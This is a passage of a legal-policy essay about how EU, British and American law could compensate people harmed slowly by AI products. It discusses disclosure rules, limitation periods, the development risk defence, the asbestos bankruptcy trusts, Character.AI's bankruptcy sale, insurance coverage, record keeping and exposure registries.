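Once a claimant shows that her claim is plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. The recitals allow orders to compile new documents from existing data, so a chatbot company might have to summarize experiments in which it gave random groups of users different versions of the chatbot. The order must be proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. The company can also ask for the claimant's evidence, such as her chat history. If the company fails to disclose what the court ordered, the court presumes that the product is defective. But the duty to disclose covers only evidence the company has, so it may be of little use once the logs are gone.

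Countries are applying the disclosure rules differently. Freeman and colleagues report that Denmark's bill expressly lets courts order the creation of new documents, whereas Finland's limits orders to existing evidence and rules out fines. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) warns companies that many member states do not protect communications with in-house lawyers. A company could therefore find it harder than Workday did to keep its bias tests from claimants.

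In a statement in the Bundestag's *Anlagenkonvolut* (2026), Germany's national chamber of commerce criticized the German bill's disclosure rules and called for procedural fairness. The Bundesrat (2026), which represents the German states, raised concerns about the cost to manufacturers, especially makers of components. BEUC, the umbrella group for European consumer organizations, had argued that the original proposals still left consumers too much to prove, and wanted companies to bear the burden of proof. Industry has a point about small firms, which may spend more on answering a disclosure request than the claim is worth. The consumer groups have the stronger case on slow harms, because users cannot run the experiments or recover the logs themselves.

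### When a court can presume the cause

The claimant normally has to prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them. The directive relaxes this in several situations, though the company can always try to prove the opposite:

- A court presumes a defect if the company withholds evidence, if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that damage, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage.
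- It presumes causation if the product is defective and the damage is of a kind typical of that defect.
- It presumes a defect, causation or both if technical or scientific complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove, and the claimant shows that they are likely.

Courts decide what damage is typical mainly from similar cases. The first victims of a slow harm have no such cases, so they will depend on the rule about excessive difficulty. The recitals give machine learning and the link between a medicine and a later illness as examples of complexity, and under them, a claimant does not have to explain how an AI system works. Reed Smith reports that the Finnish and Swedish bills use less demanding wording than "excessive difficulties", which may conflict with the directive.

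The rule's effect depends largely on what "likely" means. Suppose a defect in a chatbot raises the rate of depression among its users by half. The usual formula then gives a 33% probability that the defect caused a particular user's depression. If "likely" means more likely than not, a user with no other evidence still loses. The rule would then add little in Ireland, where that is already the ordinary civil standard, but more in Germany, where the judge normally has to be convinced. If "likely" means a serious possibility, 33% could be enough. The recitals criticize standards that demand a high degree of probability, but they give no figure.

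A company could also object to a court presuming both the defect and causation. Suppose there is a 60% chance that a chatbot was defective and a 60% chance that such a defect would have caused a user's depression. The chance that a defect caused it is then 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%, so the company could have to pay although it was probably not responsible. The objection is fair, but ordinary trials have the same problem whenever a claimant proves several uncertain facts separately.

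Evidence about the individual may matter more than statistics. In 2017 the Court of Justice considered the case of a man who developed multiple sclerosis soon after a hepatitis B vaccination. It held that judges could infer causation from facts such as the timing and his lack of a family history of the disease, even without scientific agreement. But it also held that the law could not make this inference automatic. Timing is much weaker evidence when an illness appears eleven years after a person stopped using a product.

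### An illness diagnosed in 2041

Suppose a company puts a chatbot on the European market in March 2027. A woman uses it until 2030, and in May 2041 a doctor diagnoses her with an illness caused by a defect in the chatbot.

Under the 2024 European law, a claimant has three years to sue from the day she knew, or reasonably should have known, of the damage, the defect and the company responsible. Requiring knowledge of the defect favors claimants. A user who realizes that a chatbot is making her ill, but has no reason to suspect bad design, may still have time to sue, much as the Breathitt school district in Kentucky did.

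The long-stop, however, normally ends her claim ten years after the chatbot reached the market, in March 2037. If the latency of a personal injury prevented her from suing within those ten years, the period is 25 years and ends in March 2052. The 1985 directive had no such extension.

| What happens | Last date to sue |
|---|---|
| She has no symptoms before 2041 and learns of the defect with her diagnosis | May 2044 |
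| She has no symptoms before 2041 and learns of the defect in 2050 | March 2052 |
| She has symptoms from 2035, blames overwork, and learns the real cause in 2041 | May 2044 if the court accepts that her injury was latent, otherwise March 2037 |
| The chatbot reached the market in March 2026, under the old law | March 2036 |

People harmed slowly by AI will often resemble the woman who blamed her symptoms on overwork. The recitals describe the longer period as being for symptoms that are "slow to emerge", but hers emerged in time to sue, and she learned their cause only later. She could argue that an injury is still latent while its early signs are too vague to recognize, and cite the human rights rulings against Switzerland's long-stop. She would need medical evidence, and a court could easily disagree. Someone whose condition worsens a little every year from the start has an even weaker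 claim to the longer period.

### Whether an update starts a new period

The ten-year period runs from when the company first makes the product available in the EU. Users of cloud software don't receive separate copies, so a company might argue that the period starts on the same date for all of them. A person who signed up in 2036 for a chatbot launched in 2027 would then have only a year of protection, even against a sudden injury.

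A substantial modification starts both periods again. Where safety law sets a threshold for what counts as substantial, as the EU's AI Act does for high-risk AI systems, that threshold applies. Otherwise, the change must alter the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer did not foresee in its first risk assessment, and it must also change the hazard, create a new one or increase the risk. According to the recitals, an update or an AI system's continuous learning can qualify.

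A security fix would not restart the liability period. A new underlying model might, if it turned a writing assistant into a companion that remembered its users and made them more dependent. A model sold under a new name is probably a new product in any case. A company may avoid a restart by listing many possible changes in its first risk assessment, so regulators should be wary of very long lists.

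If the company in the example substantially modified the chatbot in March 2029, the woman's 25-year period would end in 2054 instead of 2052. But she would have to show that the modified version harmed her, which could be hard if she mostly used the chatbot in 2027 and 2028. It could be even harder for someone who had used a dozen versions.

### Risks that nobody could have discovered

A company escapes liability if it proves that the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time could not have revealed the defect. Lawyers call this the development risk defence. The company's own ignorance is not enough. The defence may be a company's best one against claims for slow harms, because a three-month test cannot reveal an effect that takes ten years to appear.

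The relevant time is when the product reached the market or the period when the manufacturer controlled it, which lasts as long as the manufacturer can update it. If researchers found good evidence of harm in 2029, while the company was still updating the chatbot, the company would struggle to use the defence for harm after that date. If the evidence appeared only in 2035, after the company had closed the service and given up control, the defence would probably succeed. The outcome is less clear if the service was still running in 2035 but the woman had stopped using it in 2030. A court might require the company to show that the defect could not have been discovered at any time while it controlled the chatbot, which seems harsh for harm that was already done.

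AI companies can easily test different versions of their products on random groups of users, so they may find the defence harder to prove than drug companies of the 1950s would have. If the harm begins within months, a court could decide that such a test would have revealed the defect, even though nobody ran one.

Governments can remove the defence, but so far few have. Freeman and colleagues found in August 2026 that Croatia and Hungary had kept it in their new laws, and that bills in Cyprus, the Czech Republic, Denmark, Germany, the Netherlands, Slovakia and Sweden also kept it. Hungary makes an exception for medicines used as instructed, and Germany for genetically engineered products. The Dutch government saw no indication that removing the defence would be desirable, according to the *PLD implementation tracker*. Finland has long disallowed the defence and its bill would continue to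 do so, which means a Finn could win a case that a German harmed by the same chatbot would lose. A country that keeps the defence can still remove it later for specific products, and companion chatbots would be a reasonable candidate, but it must show that the removal is proportionate and in the public interest.

Many countries were late in adopting the directive into national law. Reed Smith counted three that had finished by August 2026 (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania) and twelve with drafts, while Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress. Germany published its law on 27 October, but *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reports that Austria's government had not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December. In a country that misses the deadline, a claimant generally cannot enforce the directive directly against a private company. Judges must interpret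 existing national law to match the directive as far as they can, but this may not be enough to create a 25-year period.

### What the AI Liability Directive would have added

In 2022 the European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive, which it withdrew in 2025. It would have applied to claims based on fault and covered any damage that national law recognized, including lost money and discrimination in some countries. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems even before a claimant sued. Courts would also have presumed a link between a company's fault and what its AI system did if the fault had probably influenced the system. The claimant would still have had to prove that the system's output caused her damage.

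A job applicant could have used this presumption if a company had ignored a legal duty to check its hiring software for age bias. The court could have presumed that this failure led to her low ranking, but she would have had to prove that the ranking was why she didn't get the job. The presumption would have helped the radiologist much less, because she would struggle to prove that using the software eroded her skill at all. The proposal also left time limits to national law. Its withdrawal was therefore a bigger loss for people with hidden financial harm than for people with slow illnesses.

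The European Parliament debated the issue again in October 2026. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that Socialist and Green members called for new liability rules. The Green member Kim van Sparrentak compared harmful AI to an exploding phone charger, whose manufacturer has to pay. The 2024 directive already treats AI and chargers alike for injuries, but it does not cover harm from systems that companies are still testing, which she also wants to include. Arba Kokalari, from the centre-right, replied that the AI Act is already a full rulebook. But the AI Act regulates companies without giving injured people a right to damages, so this reply does not really answer the complaint.

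### Britain

England's product liability rules are still based on the 1985 directive. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of judges and lawyers, writes non-binding statements on how English law applies to new technology. It published its final statement on AI harms on 7 July 2026 (Freshfields, *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms*, 2026). The taskforce concluded that English law can largely deal with such harms without a special regime, according to SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026).

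That is plausible for a crash, but less so for slow harms. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) notes that the final version covers material contribution in more detail. This test helped workers with dust diseases and might help the radiologist. But a flexible test does not make up for missing studies, and the statement cannot change the long-stop that Parliament enacted. CMS's *UKJT consultation* explains that the draft applied liability without proof of negligence to AI built into a physical product, and left the status of pure software to the Law Commission. In England, someone harmed by a chatbot may therefore have to prove negligence, while the owner of a defective robot would not.

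The Law Commission is reviewing Britain's product liability rules. Its consultation runs until 14 January 2027, according to its *Product liability*, and the law firm Osborne Clarke expected a final report in October 2027. Parliament would then have to act. APIL, which represents injury lawyers, has asked whether the British long-stop deadline runs from the original product or from a later software update. An answer would help, but extending the deadline for latent injuries would matter more for harms that take years to appear.

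### The United States

The main American proposal is the AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025. It would treat AI systems as products nationwide and let people sue developers over unsafe design or missing warnings. Its definition of harm includes emotional distress and financial injury, so it could reach further than the European directive. As introduced, the bill would give claimants four years from when they discovered, or should have discovered, the harm. It does not appear to have passed either chamber. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* describes senators from both parties calling for civil and criminal liability, but largely over cyberattacks by AI agents, which are sudden harms.

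For now, a claimant's deadline depends on her state. California has no general long-stop for products. Texas has a fifteen-year long-stop that runs from the sale, with an exception for diseases that appear later. Tennessee's runs for at most ten years from the first purchase, with exceptions for asbestos and breast implants but not for latent illness in general. The table applies some of these rules to the woman diagnosed in May 2041, assuming that she bought the chatbot in 2027, had no earlier symptoms and learned everything she needed to know when she was diagnosed.

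| Where she sues | Long-stop | Last date to sue |
|---|---|---|
| EU, under the new directive | March 2052 | May 2044 |
| England, without proving negligence | 2040 at the latest | Expired |
| England, in negligence | None | May 2044, or later if the court allows |
| California | None | May 2043 |
| Tennessee | 2037 at the latest | Expired |

California's law on companion chatbots took effect in January 2026. It requires companies to have a procedure for responding to users who mention suicide, and to remind users they know are minors to take a break at least every three hours. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. This would help a teenager who never received the reminders, though she would still have to prove that their absence harmed her. An adult who became depressed over six years might find no violation to sue over. New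 York also regulates AI companions, but leaves enforcement to its attorney general.

Federal law could override such rules. In July 2025, the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and asked for a bill to replace many of them, with an exception for child safety. An executive order cannot repeal state laws, but Congress could override them. If Congress exempted only child safety laws, it could displace the laws most useful to an adult whose injury emerges slowly. The effect on that person would depend largely on whether the bill also displaced ordinary injury law, including the discovery rules that allow time to sue.

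## Records, insurance and money for later claimants

The woman diagnosed in May 2041 may still be in time to sue, but she will also need records of a chatbot she stopped using in 2030 and a company or insurer that can pay her. Asbestos victims also had trouble finding old records and someone able to pay. The best-known attempt to secure money for later asbestos claimants came from a company that filed for bankruptcy while it still had plenty of money.

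### How Johns-Manville paid people who were not yet ill

Johns-Manville was one of the world's largest asbestos producers. In August 1982 it filed under Chapter 11, the part of American bankruptcy law that lets a company keep operating while a court settles how to pay its creditors. Some 16,000 people were suing it, and its own studies predicted 50,000 to 100,000 more lawsuits from people who had already breathed its asbestos. The company was worth about $1.1 billion and estimated the total cost at about $2 billion, so people who fell ill late might have found nothing left.

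The court dealt with this in four steps:

1. In 1984 it appointed a lawyer to represent people who had been near the company's asbestos but were not yet ill. Most of them did not know they would ever have a claim, so they could not speak for themselves.
2. In 1986 it approved a plan that created a trust for asbestos victims. The trust received cash, insurance money, company bonds, a right to part of the profits and up to 80% of the company's shares.
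3. It ordered everyone with an asbestos claim against Manville, then or later, to claim from the trust alone. Lawyers call this a channelling injunction. It freed the company to earn money, which kept the trust's shares valuable.
4. After appeals, the trust opened in 1988 and began paying claims in full, roughly in the order they arrived.

The trust's planners expected at most about 100,000 claims over its whole life, but it received well over that number within a few years. In 1990 it ran short of cash, and judges halted payments. Under rules adopted in 1995, the trust assigned a value to each disease and paid each claimant 10% of that value. It cut the share to 5% in 2001 and has mostly kept it between 5% and 7.5% since. At the 5% rate, a mesothelioma claim valued at $350,000 pays $17,500.

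That is very little for a fatal cancer, though paying everyone 5% is fairer than paying the first claimants in full and the rest nothing. Manville also had decades of research on who would fall ill and when. A trust for AI users would have to set its first percentage with almost no such research, so it should start low and pay more later if there are few claims.

In 1994 Congress wrote the Manville arrangement into section 524(g) of the Bankruptcy Code, and dozens of asbestos companies have used it since. The court must appoint a representative for future claimants, and at least 75% of the present claimants who vote must agree. The trust must treat similar present and future claims in much the same way and be able to take control of the company in certain circumstances.

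Section 524(g) covers only asbestos. An AI company could ask a bankruptcy court to use its general powers to approve a similar plan, but the US Supreme Court ruled in 2024, in the bankruptcy of the opioid maker Purdue Pharma, that outside asbestos cases a plan cannot free a bankrupt company's owners from lawsuits without the claimants' consent. The ruling preserves claimants' right to sue founders and investors, but it also removes the main reason for founders and investors to pay into a trust.

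### What Character.AI's bankruptcy offers later claimants

Character.AI, the company Megan Garcia sued, filed under Chapter 11 on 12 October 2026. Its finances were much weaker than Manville's. KSL's *Character.AI files for bankruptcy, agrees to sell some assets for $20 million* reports that the company estimated both its assets and its liabilities at $50 million to $100 million. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) cites a declaration by Character.AI's chief executive that the company was losing $8 million to $9 million a month. The company blamed its high costs, "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement".

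Manville reorganized so that it could keep earning money for victims, whereas Character.AI is selling its business. The court's notice, reproduced in *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), describes a sale "free and clear" of claims under section 363 of the Bankruptcy Code. Buyers pay more for a business without its old debts, and creditors then seek payment from the proceeds.

Character.ai announced the winning bids on 2 December. Disney bid $20 million for a licence to some of the technology and certain other assets. Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC bid more than $32 million, in cash and other consideration, for the app, the brand and the AI models (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026)). The cash part of that bid is $24.7 million, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in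 bankruptcy auction* (2026). A judge is due to consider both sales on 7 and 8 December.

Together the bids bring in about $45 million in cash. *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (Smalley, 2026) describes a government filing that puts the number of monthly users at 12 million. That comes to less than $4 per user, before lawyers and other creditors take their share. K.G.M.'s jury set her compensation alone at $3 million, and fifteen awards of that size would use up all the cash.

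Rijo (2026) reports in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* that the buyer's contract of 16 November requires a court order, before the sale closes, finding that the buyer has no liability for "any user interactions". Neither the company's announcements nor the press reports mention a trust or a representative for users whose harm has not yet appeared. The plan that eventually divides the sale money could still provide for these users.

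Someone who used Character.AI in 2025 and becomes ill in 2035 would therefore have an uncertain claim. The case is in Delaware, where the federal appeals court has ruled on a similar problem. A woman remodelled her kitchen in 1977 with products from Grossman's, a chain of shops. Grossman's went through bankruptcy in 1997, and she developed mesothelioma about ten years later. The court held in 2010 that her claim arose when she was exposed, so the bankruptcy could have ended it only if people like her had received fair notice and a fair process.

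In 2012 a federal judge in New York let a driver sue the buyer of a bankrupt truck-maker's business over a crash that happened after the sale, because she could not have known beforehand that she would have a claim. A user who fell ill in 2035 could make the same argument against Smirks and Pangs. But the Delaware court generally reads "free and clear" broadly, and the user, unlike the driver, would have been exposed before the sale. Even if she won, the buyer might not have the money to pay her. Constantin (2026), in *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*, reports that the only bidder then known for the platform had existed for one day when Character.AI picked it.

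Rijo (2026), in *Judge to overrule 40 states' objections to Character.ai's Disney sale rules*, notes that the company removed from the sale rules a paragraph that would have treated a creditor's failure to object as consent. This slightly helps later claimants, because people who are not yet ill have no reason to object. A representative could have objected for them and asked for part of the money, though the judge would have had little basis for deciding how much.

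### Which year's insurance pays

When a company has no money, its old insurance policies may be the only thing left to claim against. An occurrence policy covers injury that happens during the policy year, even if the victim sues thirty years later. A claims-made policy covers claims that people make during the policy year, usually for conduct after an agreed date. Claims-made policies are easier to price because the insurer's exposure ends soon after the policy does. They are of little use to someone whose illness develops slowly if the company has closed or changed insurers by the time she sues.

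Courts applying occurrence policies must decide when a slow injury happened. Keene Corporation's businesses had made asbestos insulation from 1948 to 1972, and by 1981 it faced more than 6,000 lawsuits. Some of its insurers argued that injury occurred when a worker breathed the dust, and others that it occurred when the disease appeared. The answer determined which policies had to pay. In *Keene v. INA* (1981), a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., held that breathing the fibres, carrying them in the lungs and falling ill were all part of the injury. Any insurer whose policy was in force at any of those times had to pay in full, up to the policy's limit. Keene could choose which insurer paid, and that insurer could ask the others to contribute.

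The judges worried that, if only the appearance of disease counted, insurers could stop selling cover once they knew a wave of illness was coming. AI users could face the same problem. Suppose a chatbot company has ordinary occurrence policies from 2027 to 2029, and every later policy excludes AI. A man uses the chatbot from 2027 to 2032, becomes ill in 2040 and wins $1 million from the company, which by then has no money of its own.

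| Rule | Years that count | What the insurers pay |
|---|---|---|
| Appearance of illness only | 2040 | $0 |
| Exposure only, divided by years | 2027–2032 | $500,000 |
| *Keene* | 2027–2040, any one policy | $1,000,000, if the limit is high enough |
| All years, divided equally | 2027–2040 | About $214,000 |
| Claims-made policies | Year of the claim | $0 |

American states still differ on which rule to use. Some courts that divide losses by time leave out years when nobody could buy insurance, which would raise the fourth figure. *Keene* is the best rule for the man, but it can be hard on an insurer that collected one year's premium.

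Even under *Keene*, he would need to show the "bodily injury" that general liability policies cover. Courts disagree on whether that includes depression without physical harm. The radiologist's lost skill almost certainly does not qualify.

### Policies that exclude AI

Insurers have begun to exclude AI from their policies. Verisk, whose standard wording many American insurers use, issued optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. One removes bodily injury arising from generative AI from a general liability policy. In 2025 the insurer W. R. Berkley introduced a broader exclusion for policies that cover directors' liability and professional mistakes. It can defeat a claim that arises from almost any use or development of AI. Other insurers sell cover designed for AI, but mostly for errors and poor performance. If such a policy is claims-made, it covers only claims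 made during the policy period, so one sold today would not help someone who falls ill in 2040.

The insurers' caution is reasonable. One flawed chatbot update could harm users everywhere at once, whereas car crashes are mostly independent of one another, and nobody has the data to price a harm that might take twenty years to appear. But the exclusions leave the loss with the user if the AI company becomes insolvent. They also make policies from before 2026 unusually valuable, because many don't mention AI, so companies and their lawyers should keep copies permanently.

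### When nobody can find the insurer

British asbestos victims often found that their employer had closed and that nobody knew who had insured it. Since 1972, employers have had to insure against injuries to their workers. A later rule made them keep the certificates for forty years, but the government abolished it in 2008. Insurers now record policies in a central database, but many older policies are missing from it.

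Since 2014 the Diffuse Mesothelioma Payment Scheme has paid people in this position. It covers people diagnosed on or after 25 July 2012 whose employer negligently exposed them to asbestos and who cannot trace that employer or its insurer. Each claimant receives a lump sum that depends on their age. The scheme first paid 80% of average court damages, and raised this to 100% for people diagnosed from 10 February 2015. Insurers that now sell employers' liability cover fund the scheme through a levy based on their market share.

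Some of those insurers never covered an asbestos factory, so the levy charges them for other companies' lost paperwork. The arrangement is still sensible, because the industry collected the original premiums and was better placed than a factory worker to keep the records. A similar levy would be hard to set up for depressed chatbot users, because depression is not a signature disease. It would also make little sense if insurers had excluded AI and collected no premiums for it. In that case, the AI companies would have to pay.

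### What a claimant in 2040 would need

Suppose the radiologist sues in 2040 over software that a company launched in Europe in September 2028. Chat logs and similar records can prove exposure, but she would also want to know which version she used, what the company's tests had found and whether anyone there had raised concerns. The EU's AI Act requires some of this information to be kept for a minimum period. An amendment delayed the Act's duties for high-risk systems, which will include much medical software, and they now apply to AI in regulated products from August 2028.

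| Record | What it could help to prove | How long the company must keep it |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic logs of use | Amount and dates of exposure | At least six months |
| Technical description, including versions | Which product she used | Ten years after launch |
| Test results in the technical file | What the company could have discovered | Ten years after launch |
| Internal emails and warnings | What the company knew | No fixed period under the Act |
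| The model itself | How it behaved | No fixed period under the Act |

The logs could disappear in early 2029 and the technical file in September 2038. But under the new product liability law, a claim over a latent injury can last for 25 years, until 2053. Lawmakers could partly fix this mismatch cheaply by requiring companies to keep technical files and test results for 25 years. These documents take up little space and contain hardly any personal data.

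Ordinary chatbots are usually not high-risk systems, so the six-month minimum does not apply to their logs. The Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document those models, and a developer outside the EU must have a representative there who keeps the documents for ten years. Company policy mostly determines how long conversations are kept. In 2025 OpenAI kept a user's chats until she deleted them and then normally erased them within 30 days, while Google's Gemini app deleted activity after 18 months by default. A user who may want her chats as evidence in 2040 would be safer downloading her own copy.

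### Court orders to keep what users deleted

Courts can require a company to keep records, but usually only once someone has sued or a lawsuit is foreseeable. In May 2025 a judge in the *New York Times*' copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted, including those users had asked it to delete. The newspaper wanted to search them for copies of its articles. OpenAI objected that the order overrode its users' privacy, but a second judge upheld the order. The general duty to preserve new conversations ended that September, although OpenAI had to keep what it had already saved.

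The order shows that large-scale preservation is technically possible. But it covered only a few months, and the parties chose what to keep for a copyright dispute. A person who will become ill in 2040 cannot ask a court in 2028 to preserve records, because she does not yet know she will need them.

Keeping every conversation for decades would create its own harm, because a thief or a careless buyer could expose people's secrets. European data protection law bars companies from keeping personal data longer than necessary and gives people a right to have it erased. It makes an exception for data needed for legal claims, and lets people ask a company to keep data for their own claims. Neither provision clearly allows a company to store everyone's chats in case some users sue.

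A better compromise would be for the company to keep a record of each user's dates and hours of use, model versions and safety warnings for 25 years, but delete the text of her conversations when she asks. This record could prove exposure and support research. It would be weaker evidence that a chatbot had encouraged a particular delusion, so users should be able to choose to store the full text, encrypted, with an independent custodian.

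Character.AI's sale has made this conflict urgent. Nguyen (2026) reports in *Keeping Kids Safe* that the court ordered the appointment of a privacy ombudsman to review any sale of chats. Constantin reports that the conversations of 2.1 million minors were at stake. The company now says it will not transfer under-18 accounts or their data to the buyer, but it does not explain in its announcement what will happen to them. Deleting them would protect the children's privacy but might destroy their evidence. In California, where the two-year limit usually starts at 18, a child who was 13 in 2026 might sue as late as 2033. The judge could have a custodian hold the data under seal and release a child's chats only to that child, her guardian or a court.

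The states also want the court to keep models trained on sensitive data out of the sale. Jones (2026) supports them in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* and points out that deleting chats does not remove what a model has learned from them. He cites cases in which the Federal Trade Commission made companies destroy models built on improperly obtained data. Destroying a model prevents a company from profiting from such data, but it also prevents anyone from testing the model. A sealed copy that only court-approved experts could run would largely address both concerns.

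### Whether companies should preserve retired models

An expert with access to the original model could run the exposure again, which no asbestos expert could do. Suppose a man claims that in 2028 a chatbot reinforced his delusions. The expert could give the old model 1,000 similar conversations and count how often it endorsed a false belief. If it did so in 300 of them, but in only 60 after a small change to its instructions, that would be good evidence of a defect and of a safer design.

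The experiment would not show whether the man would have become ill anyway. It could also mislead if the expert had only the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. A chatbot's behaviour also depends on its hidden instructions, filters, memory of the user and software, so a company would have to save all of these together, with the date of each change. The radiologist's experts would need the old software and the old scans.

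Old AI models are cheap to store. A model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Keeping it secure costs more, since a thief could misuse an old model with weak safeguards. Software from 2028 may also be hard to run in 2040. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. Its reasons had little to do with injured users, and a promise that may end with the company would not protect people in the position of Character.AI's users. A legal duty to preserve models would need to survive bankruptcy, perhaps by requiring companies to deposit each major version with a public archive.

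### Registries and medical monitoring

Preserved records help people who already suspect a harm, while an exposure registry can help detect one by listing people who had contact with a suspected cause and following their health. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, dust from the World Trade Center's collapse covered lower Manhattan, and nobody knew what it would do to the people who had breathed it. In 2003 and 2004, about 71,000 of them joined a New York City registry, which has surveyed them repeatedly since. A separate federal health programme, created by a law signed in 2011, offers rescue workers regular examinations and treats people for listed illnesses. Congress has authorized it until 2090.

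The programme will attribute mesothelioma to the attacks only if it appears at least 11 years after the person's first exposure. For most other solid tumours, the minimum latency is four years. A cancer that appears sooner probably started before the attacks.

The most convincing early evidence came from the city's fire department, which had been testing its staff's lungs for years. Researchers could compare the same people before and after, and found that rescue workers had lost about as much lung function in one year as they would normally lose in twelve. Other groups had no earlier measurements. Raw comparisons with the general public can exaggerate the harm, because people who felt ill may have been more likely to join the registry, and regular examinations find cancers that would otherwise go unnoticed for years.

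An AI registry should test people before they become heavy users. For radiologists, it would record which software and version they used, for how many hours, and whether they saw the software's marks before judging a scan themselves. It would also record their results on a yearly test of reading old scans without AI. For chatbot users, it would record products, hours and kinds of use, sleep, earlier illnesses and answers to regular mental health questionnaires. The registry would need light users for comparison and an independent body to hold the data.

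Such a registry could also be part of a settlement. In 2005 the chemical company DuPont settled a lawsuit by people whose drinking water it had contaminated with a PFAS chemical. The settlement paid for about 69,000 of them to give blood samples and health histories, and for three epidemiologists to study the results. DuPont also agreed not to dispute general causation for any disease the epidemiologists found a probable link to. By 2012 they had found a probable link between the chemical and six diseases. Claimants waited seven years, but then had evidence that few could have paid for themselves. An AI company with enough money could agree to the same terms.

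Monitoring everyone who uses a chatbot is harder to justify. Examining millions of people would produce many false alarms, and there may be no treatment for those who test badly. A registry of perhaps 50,000 volunteers would be a more sensible start. Its rules would also have to address time limits, because a poor result could start the three years a radiologist has to sue. Companies that help pay for a registry should have to agree that its test results will not start that period.
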